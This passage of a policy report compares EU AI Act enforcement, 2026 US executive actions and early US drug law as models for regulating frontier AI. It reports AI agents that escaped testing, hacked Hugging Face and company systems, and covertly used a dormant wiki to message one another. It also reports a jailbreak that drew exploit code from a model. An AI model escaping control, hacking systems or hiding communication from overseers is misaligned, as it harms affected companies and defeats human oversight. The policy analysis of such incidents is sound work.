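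The duty to mitigate goes beyond disclosure. The EU requires a provider to reduce the risk, although the Act doesn't specify by how much, whereas California only requires a developer to follow its own framework. The EU's first stage therefore combined disclosure with the kind of general binding duty that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

### The Code of Practice

A duty to "mitigate systemic risk" gives engineers little practical guidance, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission says most relevant providers have signed.

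The rules on incidents show how the Code turns a duty into a procedure. Signatories must look for incidents in press reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group. After its first report on an incident, a company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report is due within:

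- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The last two deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

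Signing the Code gives a company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but doesn't exempt it from the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses them. The AI Office also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. If the Commission later fines a signatory, the amount must take into account the company's commitments under the Code.

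### The powers and what the Commission must show

The Commission usually begins with informal talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a notice on its website, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice. This approach resembles the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid, but the Act does not require the Commission to work through every level.

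Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. It must state in its request the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model after consulting the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can do this only if the information it requested was insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The second ground does not require an earlier request for information, and an alert from the scientific panel would support it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code.

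**Requiring changes or withdrawal.** Under *Article 93*, the Commission can take three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation, require mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The article sets no further test for a withdrawal or recall, so as worded it lets the Commission have a model taken off the market without an evaluation, even though the Commission needs one before it can require a company to add a safeguard. In practice, a recall without an evaluation would be difficult to defend as necessary. The order of the powers still matters, because a provider that delays access to its model also delays the evaluation the Commission needs before it can order mitigation.

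A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. Article 93 doesn't specify how long a restriction lasts or how the Commission should lift it. It doesn't provide for an emergency order either, although the Commission could skip the optional dialogue if it had to act quickly.

**Fining the provider.** The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, ignored a request or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

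The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Fines also make the other powers enforceable. Article 93 uses the word "requesting" for a withdrawal, but a provider that refuses can be fined the full amount.

### Phasing by date

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission could enforce the duties from 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office received information, held dialogues with providers and built the staff and procedures it would need.

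Later amendments did not move these dates. The AI Omnibus, adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (AI products for sensitive uses) to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the Omnibus was still being negotiated, that the delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

A fixed date kept companies from delaying the Commission's powers by disputing evidence of danger, as Casper and colleagues fear they would if a trigger required such proof. It also gave companies two years' notice. But legislators can postpone a date under pressure, as they did for high-risk systems, and a fixed date does not move forward when an incident happens early. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the powers began. On 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after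 rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was still only holding talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. If those attacks had come a year earlier, the Commission would have had to wait a year to use its powers.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing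 and monitoring after release.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their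 safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission had the answers by 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

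The power to evaluate models may be the hardest to use. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had restricted the model's release outside the United States. A fine would not help much if a provider's own government forbade it to give access. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

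Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has around 125 employees, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and they also work on other parts of the Act. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In November, it and other groups sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, urging full enforcement of the Act. They wanted the Commission's requests to be followed by evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

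### Models that escape before release

The attacks of summer 2026 happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers that stage. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places a product on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

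The Commission rejects this reading. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk runs "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier added that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The notification rule supports the Commission's view, because a provider must notify it once the provider knows that a model will pass the compute threshold. That can be long before release.

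Even if the Commission is right about the duties, its strongest power, recall, is poorly suited to these cases because it can't recall a model that nobody has sold. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify the mitigation they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Article 93 would require an evaluation before such an order.

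### Near misses

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Summaries by the law firms Freshfields and Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, list death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face. But if a developer loses control of a model and the model does no measurable damage, the incident may fall outside both lists.

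In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web judged that the episode did not fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws would not cover it at all.

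OpenAI did file a report with the EU about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It may have filed because the definition left room for doubt and the possible fines were large. But Soares reports that, by the Commission's own account, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a platform for software developers.

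The Commission's guidelines do not address the criticism about near misses. Its draft guidance of September 2025 on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for those models. The template follows the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Code mentions near misses only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident, so the Commission would learn of these warning signs after the harm had occurred.

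The Commission can use Article 91 to ask about near misses directly, and its broad questions in November may have done so, but it has to know that there is something to ask about. Virkkunen acknowledged in Lisbon that the Commission had incident reports but no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

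Insiders may fill part of the gap. The AI Office now runs an anonymous channel for people who work with providers, and companies that build on a model can file complaints about its provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Requiring a full report on every near miss could overwhelm an office of this size. A short, regular report listing each time a model got past its controls would take providers and the office less work, and would show whether this was becoming more common.

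## Washington in 2026: intervention without a statute

The US government had no powers comparable to the European Commission's in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. No federal statute defined when a frontier model was too dangerous or gave any official a power designed to hold one back. Over the next six months, the Trump administration instead used testing agreements, an executive order, export-control law and a signed pledge.

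### Mythos Preview and the testing agreements

Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it was so good at finding them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations early access for defensive work.

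Anthropic itself decided not to put the model on general sale. If it had sold the model generally, California's SB 53 would have required the company to do little more than publish a report and follow its own safety framework.

Federal officials could test models if developers agreed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

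CAISI evaluates models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert notes. This helps because a model that refuses a dangerous request reveals little about what it could do for someone who got round the refusal. But the agreements cover only testing and research, so they give CAISI no authority to delay a release after a bad result.

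### The June executive order

Concern about Mythos also led to an executive order, according to *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft made it voluntary, with up to 90 days of government access before release, while companies wanted 14. In May Trump put off signing the order after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly warned him that it would slow the United States in its race with China. The version he signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days.

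*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Like many triggers, this process combines a measurement with an official finding, but the finding activates no compulsory power. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

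Officials finished the detailed framework by their deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026). It leaves out open models, although nobody can recall them after release.

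In September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also said Congress needed to see the framework to write its own.

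### The export-control directive

Ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing under the order, the administration imposed a licence requirement under a different law. The order allowed this because its general provisions preserved agencies' existing authority.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Such a technique for getting past safeguards is called a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials about the research.

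At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

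Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the act also lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department does this through an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and is private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to bar every foreigner from a product.

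Lutnick's stated reason was the risk of military-intelligence use, and he did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's findings. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's fuller public explanation and Anthropic's account. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

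Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it, and a group of security professionals made a similar point in an open letter. If the company was right, removing Fable did little to keep these abilities from attackers. It also took a useful tool away from defenders. Still, nobody disputed that the underlying model was dangerous without its safeguards, and officials who had just heard of a way past them could not know how much else it would unlock. They learned of the bypass from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, rather than through a disclosure law or from CAISI.

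The main doubt about the order's legality is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

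The government could respond that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because export rules generally do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. That argument would support a control on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use. It is harder still to justify excluding every Canadian and Briton under a rule about military intelligence in a few countries.

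**How the restriction ended.** On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risk (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong.

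Anthropic also made broader promises to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the government lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Some of these commitments extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government. But the company negotiated while its newest products depended on the department's decision, so the result is hard to call entirely voluntary.

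Anthropic publicly objected to the directive but complied and negotiated. Its customer Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. Such a case is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. If a decision rests on classified information, the government may also show that information to the judge without the other side present, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action*. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court had little reason to decide whether they had been lawful.

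The directive may also have influenced other companies. On 26 June, shortly after the government forced a competitor's models offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability.

### The White House Accord

After the summer's attacks by escaped agents, the administration returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company promised to:

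- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an external auditor or evaluator assess the controls independently;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that problems are fixed.

The accord's promise about hacking covers conduct during training, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such conduct. But the accord doesn't specify a test that a model must pass. It also doesn't set a common audit method or provide for government-appointed auditors, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

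The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance. A company can therefore meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract, and no date has been set for the auditor to finish.

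The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A signatory that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the accord but could face one under other laws. If a company copied its promises into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, California could fine it for breaking them. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises might also be sued for misleading the public.

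### How the tools compare

| | Testing agreements | June executive order | Export directive | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tests can begin before release | Two months to write the framework | Effective the same day | First deadlines three months after signing |
| Legal basis | Agreement with each developer | Presidential instructions to agencies; companies volunteer | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | None beyond the pledge |
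| Predictability | Outline public | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished | No warning or published standard | Tasks and dates public; audit standards undecided |
| Review by a court | Little to review, since nobody is compelled | The order creates no enforceable rights | Possible on narrow grounds | No legal duty to enforce |

Only the directive could stop a company that refused to cooperate, but it was also the least predictable of the four. The directive worked quickly because an existing statute let the department act without first making a public rule. Congress could write an equally fast but more predictable emergency power for AI models by stating what officials must find, how long an order lasts and who hears an appeal. Several bills now attempt this.

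### Voluntary measures or a statute

Trump's executive order credits American AI's success partly to the removal of "bureaucratic constraints", and presents cooperation with industry as the way to deploy secure technology quickly. Sacks called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation. The leading companies welcomed the order, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right". Voluntary arrangements are also easy to revise, which helps when nobody yet knows which tests will matter. The accord's signatories acknowledged that it might later make sense to turn their commitments into law, so the administration can present voluntary measures as a first stage.

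The summer's events partly support this view. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before release, and the two sides agreed on a fix in under three weeks. But the fix came after a compulsory order. Without that order, officials would have had only a request that, by Sacks's account, Anthropic had already refused.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the executive order but said voluntary frameworks were "not enough" because government must be able to block a release that threatens national security. Others worried more about arbitrary use of government power. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that export law was no "roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should work with Congress on a law for dangerous models. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared that officials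 could use their role in choosing early partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the company was challenging the label in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts do not prove that the June directive was a punishment, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

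In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic asked that the power to block releases be part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. A regulator could use such a scale as part of a trigger, but it would need its own testers to assign the scores, since a developer has an incentive to score jailbreaks of its own product low.

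## US drug law, 1906 to 1962: from labels to approval

US drug law took 56 years to move from disclosure to government approval before sale. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly required honest labels. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, and in 1962 it barred them from selling one until the government approved it. This was legislative escalation, since each step needed a new statute, and both times Congress acted only after a disaster.

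### What the 1906 act required

Congress's *Pure food act* (1906) made it a crime to ship a "misbranded" or "adulterated" drug from one state to another. A drug was misbranded if its label was false or misleading, or omitted the amount of any of eleven listed substances it contained, including alcohol, morphine, cocaine and heroin. It was adulterated if it was weaker or less pure than the seller claimed. A drug sold under a name listed in the official reference books also had to meet the standard given there, unless its label gave a different one.

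A company could therefore sell a syrup containing heroin to anyone, as long as the label gave the amount. It could also sell a new medicine without testing it, and it did not have to name any ingredient other than the eleven the law listed. Government chemists analysed samples. If they found a violation, the Secretary of Agriculture referred it to federal prosecutors, who could ask a court to seize the goods or fine the seller. The maximum fine for a first illegal shipment was $200.

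### How the Supreme Court narrowed the act

In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 act did not cover false promises of a cure, which the government's lawyers had called the "one great misbranding evil" of the trade. Johnson, a Missouri seller, had shipped "Cancerine" tablets and other remedies as a treatment for cancer, and prosecutors alleged that he knew they did not work. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that the act covered only false statements about a drug's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity.

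Holmes pointed out that the act's examples all concerned what was in the package. Congress had also left the initial finding to chemists, who could check ingredients but were less suited to judging medical effects. He doubted that Congress had meant to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart". The three dissenting justices noted that Johnson's labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", so he was using the disclosure law to advertise his product.

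Congress amended the act in 1912 to cover false and fraudulent claims about cures. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915) shows that this wording required prosecutors to allege that the seller intended to deceive. A seller who sincerely believed in a useless medicine could keep selling it. Prosecutors had to prove intent until the 1938 act, 27 years after *Johnson* (FDA, 2018).

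An inspector can use a laboratory test to check a statement about ingredients, but Holmes saw a promised cure as closer to a prediction. An AI developer's statement that its model poses little catastrophic risk is also partly a prediction. A prosecutor who relied on SB 53's ban on false statements about such risk could expect the defence to argue along similar lines.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

By the 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now enforced the 1906 act, wanted a stronger law. It exhibited dangerous and worthless products that were all legal, and a reporter named the display "The American Chamber of Horrors". But the bill to replace the act stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history.

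In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients with streptococcal infections had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and the company sent out 633 shipments. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but the law did not require any. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981).

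The 1906 act did not require anyone to report deaths either. Doctors in Tulsa alerted the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the FDA heard three days later from a physician in New York. Its inspectors found that Massengill already knew of the deaths and had sent more than 1,000 telegrams asking for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a stronger warning and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. With help from local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

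The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir". The word implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none, so the agency charged misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner, complained of having to rely on a "technical and trivial charge". The Commerce Department improvised similarly when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

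### The 1938 act: sale unless the government objected

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as Congress passed it in June 1938, barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The company had to submit full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials postponed that date, to the 180th day at the latest, or refused the application after offering a hearing.

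The company carried the burden of proof. Officials could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, if the results did not show the drug to be safe, or if they had too little information to decide. But if the agency failed to act because it was short of staff or time, the drug went through. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to the FDA, so this was a real possibility.

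Stopping a drug was harder once it was on sale. Officials could suspend an application only after notice and a hearing, and only if they found that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or that the application contained an untrue statement. A company could appeal a refusal or suspension in court, but the order normally stayed in force during the appeal.

The act did not require proof that a drug worked, and the FDA could not demand it. The agency did consider effectiveness when it judged risky but lifesaving drugs, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). The act also exempted drugs that experts were still investigating, and in practice nobody supervised the tests on patients.

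### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The 1962 law began as an effort to save patients money. In hearings that opened in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver examined how companies patented slightly changed versions of existing drugs and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted on these complaints without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies outside the United States.

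Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, judged that its maker had not tested it adequately. But the exemption for investigations had let the drug reach patients. Seidman recounts that the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients and had no legal duty to say that the drug was experimental. Women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies. The EU's AI Act may have a similar gap for models still in testing.

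Under Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company could no longer sell a new drug without government approval. Officials had 180 days to approve the application or offer a hearing. If they missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The company also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. The act defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including tests on patients, by qualified experts.

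The amendments allowed the government to require reports of animal tests before a company tried a drug on people. Investigators had to obtain patients' consent unless they thought it impractical or against the patient's interests. After approval, the company had to keep records and report its experience with the drug as regulations required. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare could suspend approval immediately if he found an "imminent hazard to the public health". He had to make that decision himself and then offer the company a quick hearing. A suspension could take effect as quickly as the June 2026 export directive, but the law specified in advance who could decide, what he had to find and how the company could respond.

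A Cato Institute article (2024) disputes the usual view that thalidomide proved the new law was needed. The FDA had not rejected the drug when the harm emerged, and the article argues that there is no reason to think the agency would never have approved it. It quotes two drug researchers who believed that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The objection is sound for the effectiveness requirement, since the drug worked as a sedative. It is weaker for the rules on trials, which addressed how American patients had received the tablets.

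### How the burden of proof and the default changed

| | 1906 act | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company had to show before sale | Nothing | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Outcome if officials did nothing | Drug on sale at once | Drug on sale after 60 days, or later if postponed | Drug stays off the market |
| How officials could stop a drug before sale | They could not | Find that the evidence did not show safety | Find that the evidence did not show safety or effectiveness |
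| How officials could stop a drug after sale | Persuade a court that it was misbranded or adulterated | Also suspend the application, after a hearing, on evidence of danger | Withdraw approval if the drug was no longer shown to be safe or effective; suspend at once in an emergency |

Congress moved the burden of proof to drug companies in 1938, but until 1962 a company could sell a new drug unless the regulator objected within a fixed period. A legislature could apply the 1938 rule to AI by requiring a developer to submit evidence of safety and wait a fixed period before release. Developers would know the regulator's deadline, and a regulator with few staff could concentrate on the most worrying models. But if the regulator lacked the skill to recognise a dangerous model in that time, the developer could release it.

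Under the 1938 act, officials needed evidence of danger to suspend a drug already on sale. After 1962, they could also withdraw approval when new findings undermined the earlier proof of safety, even if nobody had yet shown that the drug caused harm.

### How long the changes took

Congress passed the 1938 act 32 years after the 1906 act, and the 1962 amendments 24 years after that. Lawmakers already had a reform bill before each of the disasters that led to the 1938 and 1962 laws, and Congress moved quickly afterward. It passed the 1938 act about nine months after Massengill's first shipments.

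Harm alone had not been enough to change the law. In 1937 Campbell reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for some years. Elixir Sulfanilamide, by contrast, killed many people within weeks, and investigators could trace the deaths to one company's product. A trigger that depends on public alarm will tend to miss slower or more scattered harms.

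A disaster can also help pass a bill written for another problem. The 1938 act fitted its disaster fairly well because, according to the FDA's history, the elixir deaths reshaped its drug provisions. In 1962, however, the alarm was about safety, but much of the bill concerned whether drugs worked. California may be following a similar path, since its expert panel responded to the attacks of 2026 partly by reviving ideas from SB 1047.

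Built-in escalation would not have removed all of this delay. Nobody could have written the 1962 standard of proof in 1906, when controlled clinical trials were not yet an established method. A duty to check new medicines for toxicity would have been much easier to foresee.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

The economist Peltzman estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted each year's number from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs that companies had already developed. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced about 16.

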